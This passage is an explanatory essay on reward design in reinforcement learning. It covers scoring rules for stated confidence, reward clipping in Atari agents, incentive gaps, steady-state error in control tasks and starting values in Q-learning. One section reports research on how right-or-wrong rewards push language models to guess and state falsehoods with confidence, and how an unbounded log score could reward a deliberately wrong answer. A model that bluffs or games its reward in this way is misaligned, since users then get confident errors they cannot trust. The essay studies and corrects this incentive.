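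In the parcel example, 1 is also the median of all four landing places, so an unbounded linear penalty would put the cart there too. If the probability of the far landing place rises to 0.40 and the others shrink in proportion, to 0.28, 0.16 and 0.16, the mean moves to 4.48 and the overall median to 2, but the best place under the bounded bonus is still 1. Moving the far landing place from 10 to 20, with the original probabilities, shifts the mean to 5.6 and leaves both the median and the bounded bonus's best place at 1. The best place under an unbounded linear penalty therefore depends on how likely the far outcome is but not on how far away it is, while the best place under the bounded bonus depends on neither as long as the cart waits near the cluster.

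Under the linear bonus, the best waiting place jumps from 1 to 10 once the probability of landing at 10 passes about 46 percent, whereas under the quadratic penalty it moves gradually to 10. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) note in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* that small changes in a task's rewards or transitions usually change the best policy only a little, but sometimes change it abruptly.

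### Reporting a probability

The same arithmetic applies to a statement of confidence. Suppose someone thinks an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. The target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the stated confidence q plays the role of the waiting place. The target's mean is 0.7 and its median is 1.

With a quadratic penalty, the average loss for a report of q is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is 0.21 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the best policy is to report honestly. With a linear penalty, the average loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q. This is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 1, so the best policy is to claim certainty. Statisticians call a score proper if an honest report always gives the best average. The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, is proper, but the linear score is not.

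With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an answer that has a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.7 on average, whether the speaker sounds certain or doubtful. "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns more on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models, the programs behind chatbots, state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise a model for such tests encourage it to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of t. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5,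 the penalty is 1 point, and an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right earns 0.4. With t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2), so the same answer loses 0.2 and the model should say that it doesn't know.

Rewarding abstention has a similar effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, then answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 40 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reports that training language models with a moderate reward for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

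Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence as a number. Their reward is 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p loses p(1 − p) on average, so the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability honestly. A model could avoid the squared error by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, but it would then earn 0 points, which is never more than p².

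Damani and colleagues proved this and showed that it also holds for other bounded proper scores. It fails for the logarithmic score, which has no lower bound. That score adds ln q when the answer is right and ln(1 − q) when it is wrong. With a 50 percent chance of being right, an honest report earns 0.5 + ln 0.5 on average, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest report earns on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 percent.

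They tested the quadratic version on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0 is ideal.

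| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, minus squared confidence error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The quadratic score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly removed the calibration error. On the other six tests, training with the right-or-wrong reward made the model's calibration worse. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the two rewards gave almost equal accuracy, but the calibration error was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the quadratic score.

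The models trained with the quadratic score also learned to write an analysis of their uncertainty, which could have explained the improvement. Damani and colleagues checked this by asking the model rewarded only for correct answers to write the same kind of analysis. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the quadratic score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward. The experiment compared a quadratic score for confidence with no such score, so it does not test whether a linear score would teach a model to claim certainty. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

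### Clipped game scores

Designers of game-playing programs have changed rewards for a practical reason and, as a side effect, changed how the programs behave. DQN (Mnih and colleagues, 2015), a form of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, learned to play many Atari video games with a single set of settings. Because the size of point rewards varies widely between games, DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) examined the effect of this clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts for 1, the same as a pellet.

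A learner trained on clipped rewards therefore maximizes something closer to the number of rewards than their total size. One such ghost is worth many pellets in the game's own score, but after clipping it is worth less than two pellets. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this a radical change in the agent's objective.

Clipping was meant to keep learning updates similar in size across games. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed it, the typical update size differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate suited them all. Their method, Pop-Art, shifts and rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its estimates in actual points stay the same. Like the harmless changes at the start of this section, this does not change the goal. With Pop-Art, update sizes differed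 by a factor of less than 100, compared with nearly 10,000 with clipping.

They then trained an improved version of DQN on 57 games, once with clipping and once with Pop-Art. With Pop-Art, the learner hunted ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher than it did with clipping. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The gains were uneven, with a median improvement of 0.4 percent and a mean of 34 percent.

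In some games, the learner scored higher when trained on clipped rewards than on the real score. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art learner, which was trained on the real score, quickly shot a mothership, which is worth many points and leads to the next level. The clipped learner ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved, which was safer and earned more points over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both learners disregard anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. The real score is the right reward only for a learner that looks far enough ahead to take the later effects of its actions into account. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that collecting many rewards regardless of size suits the design of many Atari games, which helps explain why clipping worked so well for so long.

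Later programs mostly kept the rewards as they were and compressed the learned values instead. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the network learns h(Q), where h is a function that compresses large numbers, and names Agent57 among the programs that use this method. If h always increases, the action with the largest h(Q) also has the largest Q-value.

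### Bent rewards and caution about the total

Economists use a curve like that of the quadratic penalty to describe caution. Someone who values each additional pound less than the one before will turn down a fair bet. A learner with a quadratic penalty is not cautious in the same sense, because its curve applies to each step separately, while that person's curve applies to total wealth.

An example with four-step runs and no discounting shows the difference. Cart C is off by 6 on one step of every run and exact on the other three. In each run, cart D has a 25% chance of being off by 6 on all four steps and is otherwise exact throughout. Under the quadratic penalty, C loses 36 points in every run, while D loses either nothing or 144 points, which also averages 36. Under both the linear bonus and the tiered reward, C earns 15 points in every run, while D earns either 20 or nothing, which also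 averages 15.

A learner that maximises the average return has no reason to choose C over D under any of the three rewards, although D has a one-in-four chance of a disastrous run. Policies A and B are both deterministic, so A's higher score under the quadratic penalty does not reflect caution about the total return. The quadratic penalty makes a large error at one step worse than several small ones, but it has no effect on whether bad steps fall in the same run.

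To make the learner cautious about its total loss, the designer must apply a curved penalty to that total. If the designer squares the points lost over a whole run, C's loss becomes 1,296 and D's average loss becomes 5,184, so C is clearly better. Ordinary Q-learning cannot use this rule without a change to the state, because the penalty for the next error now depends on the points already lost. Losing 36 more points adds 1,296 to the penalty if the cart has lost nothing so far, and 9,072 if it has already lost 108. The state would need to include the points lost so far.

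Squashing the learned values can make the learner slightly cautious in this way when outcomes are random, because it then averages squashed returns. If h is the square root, C's certain 15 points become 3.87, while D's three-in-four chance of 20 points averages only 3.35.

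## The strength of the incentive near the target and far from it

The three rewards have the same best policy on the simplified track, but some make it easier to learn than others. During training, the learner's Q-values are only estimates, and it can choose the wrong action where the errors are larger than the true differences between actions. The incentive gap in a state is the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative, usually the second best. At position 7 under the tiered reward, moving right is worth 41.4 and staying put is worth 0.9 × 41.4 = 37.3, so the gap is 4.1.

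*A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that the action with the largest estimate is the best action in every state if every estimate is off by less than half the smallest gap between the values of a best action and its closest rival. The best action's estimate can be too low by almost half the gap, and the rival's too high by the same amount, and the best action's estimate will still be larger. As a learner's errors shrink, it can therefore rely on its choices first where the gaps are large and last where they are small.

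### The gap along the track

The table gives the gap between the best action and the second best. At position 10 the second-best action is to step off the target, and at the other positions it is to stay put for one step.

| Position | Quadratic penalty | Bounded linear bonus | Tiered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 22.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 76.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

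A cart that steps from 10 to 9 and comes straight back loses 1 point under the quadratic penalty. For that step, it earns 4 points instead of 5 under the linear bonus, and 1 instead of 5 under the tiered reward. At the start the order is reversed. A cart that stands still at 0 under the quadratic penalty loses 100 points for that step, but postponing its remaining losses, worth 237.5 points, reduces them by a tenth. The net loss is 100 − 23.75, or about 76.2 points.

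Whether a gap of 1 is small depends on the size of the learner's errors. A neural network uses one set of weights for all its estimates, so its errors tend to be larger when the values cover a wider range. The difference in value between the target and the start is 237.5 points under the quadratic penalty, 25.8 under the linear bonus and 30.2 under the tiered reward. The gap at the target is about 0.4, 4 and 13 percent of that difference, respectively.

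Suppose the estimates are off by up to 1 percent of that difference. Under the quadratic penalty, the error can reach 2.4 points, well above half the gap at the target, so the cart may leave the target by mistake. Under the other two rewards, the error is at most 0.3 points, and the cart stays. Multiplying the quadratic penalty by 100 would not help, because the errors would grow by the same factor as the gap.

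Moving one step off the target lowers the reward equally under the quadratic penalty and the linear bonus only because the cart moves in whole units. With steps of 0.1, it would lower the reward by 0.01 points under the quadratic penalty, 0.1 under the linear bonus and 4 under the tiered reward. With steps of 0.05, it would not change the tiered reward, because the cart would still be inside the inner tier. The tiered reward therefore gives the learner a strong incentive to enter that tier but no incentive to move to its centre.

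### Cheap mistakes

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that a small gap makes mistakes more likely but less harmful. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) concludes that noise does most harm when the gap is about as large as the noise. The learner rarely misses a much larger gap, and missing a much smaller one hardly affects the return.

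Both arguments use the reward to measure harm, but the designer might measure it differently. Suppose a cart drives from 0 to 10 and then alternates between 9 and 10 forever. Compared with parking at 10, this lowers the return by 1.8 points under the quadratic penalty, which is less than 1 percent of the difference in value between start and target. The loss is also 1.8 points under the linear bonus, but that is 7 percent of the difference. Under the tiered reward, the loss is 7.3 points, or 24 percent. The cart is therefore nearly perfect as measured by the quadratic penalty, even though it spends half its time off the target after reaching it.

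Small gaps between values can also be harder to learn when all the values share a large constant. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that adding 100 to every reward led to catastrophic failure in almost all combinations of task and algorithm, even though such a constant cannot change the best policy in an endless run. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 also made every continuous-control algorithm tested perform much worse. On the simplified track, raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of parking under the linear bonus from 50 to 500, while stepping off the target still loses 1 point. Large values can also disturb a network's training in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gap.

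### Choosing a reward for its gaps

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recommend choosing, among the rewards that produce the desired policy, one with a large gap in every state. They limit rewards to between −1 and 1 because otherwise a designer could enlarge every gap by scaling up the rewards.

One experiment tested how much the choice of reward matters on a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. The researchers drew about 10 million random rewards, and 5,000 of them had the desired policy as their best policy. They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each of the 5,000 and counted how often the learner preferred the right action. The counts differed widely, although unlimited training would have led to the same policy every time.

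The second example is a row of 60 states with the goal at the right-hand end and a discount factor of 0.95. One reward gives 1 point at the goal and nothing before it, and another subtracts 1 point per step until the learner reaches the goal. The smallest gap is 0.0024 with the first reward and 0.0485 with the second.

From the far end, the goal's single point is worth 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. Wasting one step reduces this by 5 percent, or 0.0024. With the step penalty, a wasted step also adds one more penalty at the end of the journey, worth the full 0.0485. With both the goal reward and the penalty, wasting a step therefore lowers the return by 0.0509.

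As the gaps suggest, Q-learning learned faster with either reward that included a penalty than with the goal reward alone. But a step penalty also changes how a learner explores when its table starts with zeros, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gap. Better evidence comes from comparing two reward functions that both give a reward at every state. The one that Sowerby and colleagues designed for fast learning worked well, but the other, whose gap was near zero, did much worse, so frequent rewards aren't enough for fast learning.

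Besides a large gap, they looked for rewards that would still produce the desired policy if the learner discounted the future more heavily. Such rewards require less foresight from the learner. On the grid, learning was fastest when the reward tolerated an intermediate amount of discounting.

The same measure applies to the simplified track once each reward is scaled so that its largest absolute value is 1. The smallest gap anywhere on the track is then 0.0025 for the quadratic penalty, 0.17 for the linear bonus and 0.14 for the tiered reward. The quadratic penalty has its smallest gap at the target, and the other two have theirs at −10, the point furthest from the target. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses "informativeness" for the broader property of how much a reward speeds up learning, and treats it separately from whether the reward preserves the best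 policy.

### A robot arm that stops short

In Engel and Babuška's experiment, the arm starts hanging straight down and should stop horizontally, a quarter turn away. Each trial lasts 2 seconds, divided into 100 steps. The learner is an actor-critic method, which has a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). It also learns a model of the arm's motion and uses that model to work out how to improve the policy.

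The quadratic version of the reward is

−5 × (angle error)² − 0.1 × (speed)²

with angles in radians. Engel and Babuška left out any penalty for voltage, because the motor needs a constant voltage to hold the arm against gravity, and penalising it would have made some sagging worthwhile. They were therefore surprised that the arm still settled away from its target.

| Penalty | Mean steady-state error (radians) | Share of total penalty from roughly the first 10 steps | Rise time of the learning curve |
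|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1416 | over 90% | 20 s |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | about 60% | 60 s |
| Square root | 0.2492 | about 40% | learning unstable |

The shares in the third column come from using all three formulas to score one movement of an arm trained on the quadratic penalty. Squaring gives most of the weight to the large errors at the start. An error of 0.1416 is 9 percent of the initial error, but after squaring, the penalty per step is only 0.8 percent of the initial penalty.

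Discounting further reduces the weight of the late error. Without it, a constant error adds the same penalty at every step, and the total eventually exceeds any reduction in penalty made at the start, though in the paper's example this would take longer than the 100 steps of a trial. With a discount factor of 0.9, even an endless series of equal penalties adds up to only ten times the first, so the total may never exceed the early reduction.

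The speed term then favours a gentle approach. One step at 10 radians per second loses 10 points, about as much as an error of 0.1416 takes away over all 100 steps without discounting. This is why, of the two arm movements Engel and Babuška compared, the off-target one scored higher. They considered changing the weights instead of the formula, but the right weights cannot be known in advance, and too little weight on speed slows learning.

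However, comparing two movements does not show that the best movement ends off target. An arm at rest 0.1416 from the target could move towards it at 0.1 radians per second. One step at this speed adds 0.001 points to the speed penalty but lowers the position penalty by 0.0028 points in that step and every later one. A policy that slowed down early and then moved slowly to the target would therefore score higher than the movement that stopped short. A better learner might have removed the error, but it would have had to detect a gain of thousandths of a point in a task where the arm loses 12 points per step at the start.

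The explanation also fails to predict the result for the square root, which gives the most weight to late errors but left the largest error. In some experiments the arm reached its target almost exactly, while in others it oscillated or stopped elsewhere. Engel and Babuška left the reasons open. One possible reason is that small differences in position cause large changes in the policy, because the square root becomes ever steeper near zero.

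### An optimiser and a learner with the same penalty

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, tested more directly whether the penalty or the learner is at fault. They compared a deep actor-critic learner with a numerical optimiser, which served as the benchmark for the best possible run. In the task, a simulated car must keep the right distance behind another car driving at constant speed, starting with a spacing error of 5 metres and a speed difference of 5 metres per second. The penalty covers the spacing error, the control input and sudden changes in acceleration.

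| Penalty | Method | Final spacing error | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Optimiser | less than 0.001 mm | −9.12 |
| Quadratic | Learner | 27 cm | −9.24 |
| Absolute value | Optimiser | less than 0.001 mm | −19.79 |
| Absolute value | Learner | 0.29 cm | −20.30 |

Under the quadratic penalty, the optimiser's best run ended almost exactly at the right distance. The learner ended 27 cm off but lost only 1.3 percent more points than the optimiser. Under the absolute-value penalty, the learner lost 2.6 percent more points than the optimiser, but its final error was about 90 times smaller than under the quadratic penalty.

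The quadratic formula divides the spacing error by 15 metres, squares it, and gives the result a weight of one third. An error of 27 cm throughout the 600 steps of a run would lower the score by 0.065 points, or 0.7 percent of the optimiser's total. With the absolute value instead of the square, the same error would lower the score by 3.6 points, or 18 percent. Under the quadratic penalty, a learner can therefore get within about 1 percent of the best score and still leave an error that a passenger could see.

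But the absolute value made the car's acceleration change in sharp jumps. A second test, in which a car changes lanes, gave a similar pattern. The learner ended 2.3 cm from the centre of the lane with the quadratic penalty. The absolute value brought it to less than 0.1 mm from the centre but made it turn the wheel more abruptly. Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each case, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

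### Why classical control can use squares

The quadratic penalty comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the action. Engineers use the equations of motion to calculate the policy with the lowest undiscounted sum of squared error and squared effort over an infinite horizon.

In the simplest case, x is the distance from the target, u is a move of any size, the next distance is x + u, and the reward at each step is −(x² + u²). The best policy is u = −0.618x, which removes 61.8 percent of the remaining distance at every step. A cart that starts 10 units away is 0.0007 units away after ten steps.

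Engel and Babuška attribute the difference from their arm to discounting and an infinite time horizon. Without discounting, the penalties for any lasting error, however small, eventually add up to infinity. But discounting alone does not leave a lasting error in this example. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy removes 58.8 percent of the remaining distance at every step, so the cart is 0.0014 units from the target after ten steps. It seems at least as important that the engineer calculates the policy exactly. The calculated policy removes the same percentage at every distance, so it doesn't matter that the incentive near the target is tiny. A learner with noisy estimates has to detect that incentive from experience.

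Classical controllers can also have a steady-state error if holding the target takes constant effort. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot driving up a slope with a proportional controller for its speed. The robot needs force to balance gravity, and the controller supplies that force only while the speed is below the target. The usual remedy is integral action, in which the controller adds up past errors and keeps increasing the force while the error persists.

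Several groups have given learners a similar record of accumulated error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) trained four deep learning methods on the same quadratic cost as a classical controller with integral action. Both the state and the penalty included the accumulated error. On a chemical reactor and on two masses joined by a spring, all five controllers had a steady-state error of 0.00. A quadratic penalty can therefore work well in practice, but the study did not test a version without the accumulated error, so it is unclear how much that term contributed.

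Wang and colleagues left their learner's inputs unchanged and added a quadratic penalty on accumulated error. Summing errors from the start slowed training, so they either began the sum after the car had settled or gave later errors more weight. The final error fell from 27 cm to between 0.7 and 0.9 cm, without the sharp jumps in acceleration. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) instead builds an integrator into the learned controller and adds a reward term to train the learner to use it.

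*Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and gives the trained policy a false target. If a robot keeps stopping short, a conventional controller moves the target further away until the robot stops in the right place. This reduced the steady-state error in simulations of a sliding mass, a robot arm and a quadcopter, and helped a real quadcopter reach a tilt of 5 degrees more accurately.

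*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) compared four rewards on a simulated process with noise, delays and cyberattacks. The absolute-value penalty led to the highest steady-state error, and a reward for reducing both the squared error and the squared accumulated error did best overall. The learners adjusted the settings of conventional controllers instead of choosing each action directly, so the result may not carry over to a machine like the robot arm.

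### A sharper reward near the target

Designers can also strengthen the incentive close to the target. The reward in *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) includes a bonus of 0.1/(|e| + 0.05) when the error e satisfies |e| < 0.05. The bonus jumps from 0 to about 1 at that boundary and rises to 2 at the target, so the learner still gains by reducing the error further, whereas a flat bonus would give no extra reward for this. *Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills* (2025) adds a flat bonus of 2 points when a droplet is within a set distance of its target. This bonus improved convergence, and doubling it to 4 helped only slightly more.

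A narrow reward is almost flat far from the target, and a wide one is almost flat close to it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes this problem for a walking robot with an arm, where a wide reward was almost the same for an error of 2 cm as for one of 10 cm. The paper's solution is a reward that narrows as the error shrinks.

Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, added a wide and a narrow curve together. For a drone at horizontal distance d from its target, the main part of their standard reward is proportional to

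0.6e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4e^(−20d²)

If d is in metres, moving from 1 metre to 0.9 metres gains about 0.036, practically all of it from the first term. Moving from 0.1 metres to the target gains about 0.076, and 96 percent of that comes from the second term. The drone settled with an error of about 2 percent. All three trained policies used such a pair of curves for horizontal position, so the results don't show how a single curve would have performed.

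Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) compared a wide reward with a narrow one in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. Their learner controlled the voltages of the magnetic coils in a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The reward for the plasma's shape was 1 when the error was at or below a "good" value and fell to 0.1 at a "bad" value. They note that, in theory, moving these two values should hardly affect the best policy.

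In the first task, the plasma started close to the desired shape and the learner only had to hold it there. Lowering the good value to zero and halving the bad one reduced the average shape error over five training runs from 0.567 to 0.201 cm. Tightening the reward gradually during training reduced the error only to 0.490 cm. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the learner's value estimates could not adjust quickly enough to the changing reward.

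The second task required the learner to move the plasma through a series of shapes and to place two special points of the magnetic field accurately.

| Training | Average error in the position of the points |
|---|---|
| Wide reward | 0.669 cm |
| Wide reward, trained for longer | 0.541 cm |
| Narrow reward from the start | 1.199 cm |
| Wide reward first, then narrow | 0.289 cm |

The narrow reward now gave the best result when the learner had first trained on the wide one, but the worst when the learner started with it. Learners that started with the narrow reward usually failed to form the required shape, because they received almost no reward and little indication of how to improve until they were already close.

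## Finding the reward: exploration and starting values

Any reward with a flat region can cause the trouble that the tokamak learners had with the narrow reward. Inside that region, the learner's behaviour depends on the initial values in its table.

### How long a blind search takes

On the simplified track, the tiered reward is zero at every position from −10 to 8. A cart whose table contains only zeros values all moves equally, so it moves at random if it breaks ties at random. It takes 33 steps on average to get from 0 to 1, because it often drifts back towards −10 first, and each further position takes three steps longer than the last. The cart therefore needs 405 steps on average to earn its first point, at position 9, although the direct route takes nine. Under the linear bonus, it earns its first point at position 6, after 243 steps on average. The quadratic penalty causes no such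 wait because its rewards differ from the first step.

The time needed to find the reward can grow very quickly with the learner's starting distance from it. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a quadratic penalty with a narrow bell-shaped bonus. The learner has no Q-values and instead picks one number per episode at random around a mean, then shifts the mean towards numbers that scored well. In the simplest version of the model, learning time grows logarithmically with the starting distance under the quadratic penalty, but exponentially under the bonus.

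Suppose the learner must end up no farther from the target than a tenth of the bonus's width. By the formulas for the two rewards, starting six widths away instead of three takes about 20 percent longer with the quadratic penalty and more than 100,000 times as long with the bonus. This width includes the spread of the learner's random choices, so exploring more widely makes the bonus easier to find.

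### A threshold for starting values

A Q-learner can search less blindly than this if its table starts with suitable values. Matignon and colleagues worked out which values are suitable when every move earns the same ordinary reward r∞, except for a move into the goal. Let every entry start at Q₀. The first time the learner tries a move between two ordinary states, the Q-learning update gives

Q₀ + α[r∞ + γQ₀ − Q₀] = Q₀ + α(1 − γ)[r∞/(1 − γ) − Q₀]

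Collecting the ordinary reward forever gives a return of r∞/(1 − γ), and the update moves the entry slightly towards that value. The learner's behaviour before it finds the goal depends on whether Q₀ is above or below that value.

- If Q₀ is above the threshold, trying a move lowers its entry. Untried moves then look better, so the learner explores systematically.
- If Q₀ is below the threshold, trying a move raises its entry. The learner repeats familiar moves and goes round in circles.
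- If Q₀ equals the threshold, the entry stays the same and the learner walks at random.

With an ordinary reward of 0, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0. A starting value of 1 falls to 0.995 after one try. A starting value of −1 rises to −0.995, which is enough to trap the learner. If the cart moves right from position 0 to position 1 and then happens to move left, each of those moves now has the highest value at its position, so the cart goes back and forth between them until a random action breaks the loop.

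*Improving Reinforcement Learning Speed for Robot Control*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, explains that no runs of this kind were published because the robot took too long to reach the goal. The entries in the loop rise towards zero but stay negative until their magnitude is too small for the computer to represent, at around 10⁻³⁰⁸.

A step penalty of 1 point has a threshold of −10, so a table that starts at zero is optimistic. The learner therefore explores systematically, even if nobody planned it. This effect complicated Sowerby and colleagues' comparison of a step penalty with a goal reward.

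### Zero starting values under the three rewards

The ordinary reward varies under the quadratic penalty and the linear bonus, but the same reasoning applies to the first update of each entry. If the entries at the next position still have their starting values, the update raises the entry when the immediate reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. If the table starts at zero, the direction of the update depends only on the sign of the reward.

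| Reward | First try lowers the entry | First try leaves it at zero | First try raises the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | moves to any position except 10 | moves to 10 | never |
| Bounded linear bonus | never | moves to positions outside 6–14 | moves to 6–14 |
| Tiered reward | never | moves to positions outside 9–11 | moves to 9, 10 or 11 |

Starting values of zero are therefore optimistic for the quadratic penalty. After one try of each move at position 0, the entries are −4.05 for moving right, about −5 for staying and −6.05 for moving left. Moving right, the correct choice, already has the highest value.

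For the linear bonus, starting values of zero are neutral outside the band and pessimistic inside it. Suppose the cart wanders to 6 and stays there for a step, which earns 1 point. The entry for staying rises to 0.05, above the zeros of the other two moves, so the cart keeps standing there. After 30 steps the entry is about 1.4. A random pick may then take the cart to 7 for 2 points, but this raises the entry for moving right only to 0.1, so staying still has the highest entry the next time the cart is at 6. Driving on to the target is worth 44.4, compared with 10 for staying at 6 forever, but the cart needs many random picks to learn that driving on is better.

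The tiered reward has the same weakness once the cart has found a tier. A cart that settles at 9 collects 1 point per step and may be slow to try 10. But a table that starts at zero keeps the learner at the first reward it finds, and the tiered reward gives rewards at only three positions, including the target, compared with nine under the linear bonus. Starting the table at 50, the value of parking at the target, would remove the problem for both rewards.

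This may explain the results of Mukherjee, whose tables all started at zero. The learner with the linear bonus may have kept to its wide cycle because the entries for better moves were still close to zero when it stopped exploring. The tiered learner's cart could apparently reach only even positions, so the target was the only rewarded position it could settle on. It may also have found the target quickly, because it could reach only 16 positions and random moves would have landed on the target, position 10, fairly often.

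Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Nearly all early actions were random, so the table hardly affected them. The starting values could matter only through entries that the learner had seldom updated by the time it began to rely on them. Despite its optimistic table, the quadratic learner ended in a cycle and took longer to train than the linear one. Retraining the linear learner from a table of 50s, with everything else unchanged, would test the explanation.

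### Dead ends in a maze

Matignon and colleagues tested their threshold on a simulated mouse in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. The mouse chose one of four directions and moved as intended with probability 0.6. Otherwise it landed on a random neighbour of the intended square. Reaching the cheese earned 1 point and ended the trial, and everything else earned 0, so the threshold was 0. Over 50 runs, mice with starting values above 0 found the cheese sooner in the first trials than mice that started at exactly 0. They searched every corner of the maze instead of wandering. But they kept exploring after finding the cheese, so their later trials took more steps. Higher starting values made both effects stronger.

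They then replaced the goal reward with a penalty equal to the squared distance to the cheese, counted in squares and ignoring walls. When the table starts with all zeros, this penalty encourages exploration at first, as it does on the track. But after a few trials, the mouse began to get stuck in dead ends close to the cheese. It had to move away from the cheese to get out, and by then the table gave those moves lower values. The mouse could escape only by making several random moves in a row, and it rarely did.

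Matignon and colleagues treat this as a failure of exploration because they take the shortest route to the cheese to be the best policy still. In a deep dead end, it may not be. Suppose the mouse is three squares from the cheese and its moves are deterministic. Staying there loses 9 points per step, for a discounted total of −90 at γ = 0.9. If the way out leads back to a distance of six squares and then along another corridor to the cheese, the journey is worth about −104. Under this penalty the mouse does better by staying, and a better learner would stay too. If the mouse only has to back out to a distance of five, the journey is worth about −61 and leaving is better.

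The remedy was the bell-shaped bonus, with a height of 10. Every table entry started at 100, the highest return the bonus allows, so no entry started too low. With a width σ of 3.5, the bonus reached about ten squares from the cheese, and performance got worse again after about 80 trials. With σ = 2, it reached about six squares, and the mouse learned faster and showed no such decline. At a distance of six squares, the wide bonus gives 2.3 points per step and the narrow one 0.1, so a dead end there is much less attractive under the narrow bonus. The right width depends on where the dead ends are, which a designer may not know in advance.

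A safer method was to put the hint in the table's starting values and leave the plain goal reward unchanged. Entries near the cheese started slightly higher, at most 0.001, and the mouse learned much faster than it did from a table of zeros. Dead ends did no lasting harm because ordinary updates gradually overwrote the misleading values, whereas a misleading reward lasts throughout training.

### A pendulum that needs a run-up

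The second test was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The learner had to swing it back and forth to build up speed and then slow it down near the top. Matignon and colleagues used a table indexed by angle, speed and motor force, with γ = 0.97, and measured how many 20-second trials the learner needed before its first success. They averaged ten runs for each setting.

When the learner received a reward of 1 whenever the pendulum was within 45 degrees of upright, setting all starting values to zero made the task very hard because the learner moved at random everywhere else. Starting values of 0.1 worked better. The usual reward for this task is the height of the pendulum's tip, which is positive above the pivot and negative below it. With starting values of zero, the learner therefore explored systematically in the lower half and went round in circles in the upper half.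 The result was disappointing, even though this reward has a slope almost everywhere.

A narrow bell-shaped bonus with starting values of 10 did about as well as the simple reward with starting values of 0.1. Combining the bonus with a table that had higher values near the top worked best. After 10,000 trials, the pendulum stayed up for about 14 seconds under every setting, so the reward and starting values affected the speed of learning much more than the final result.

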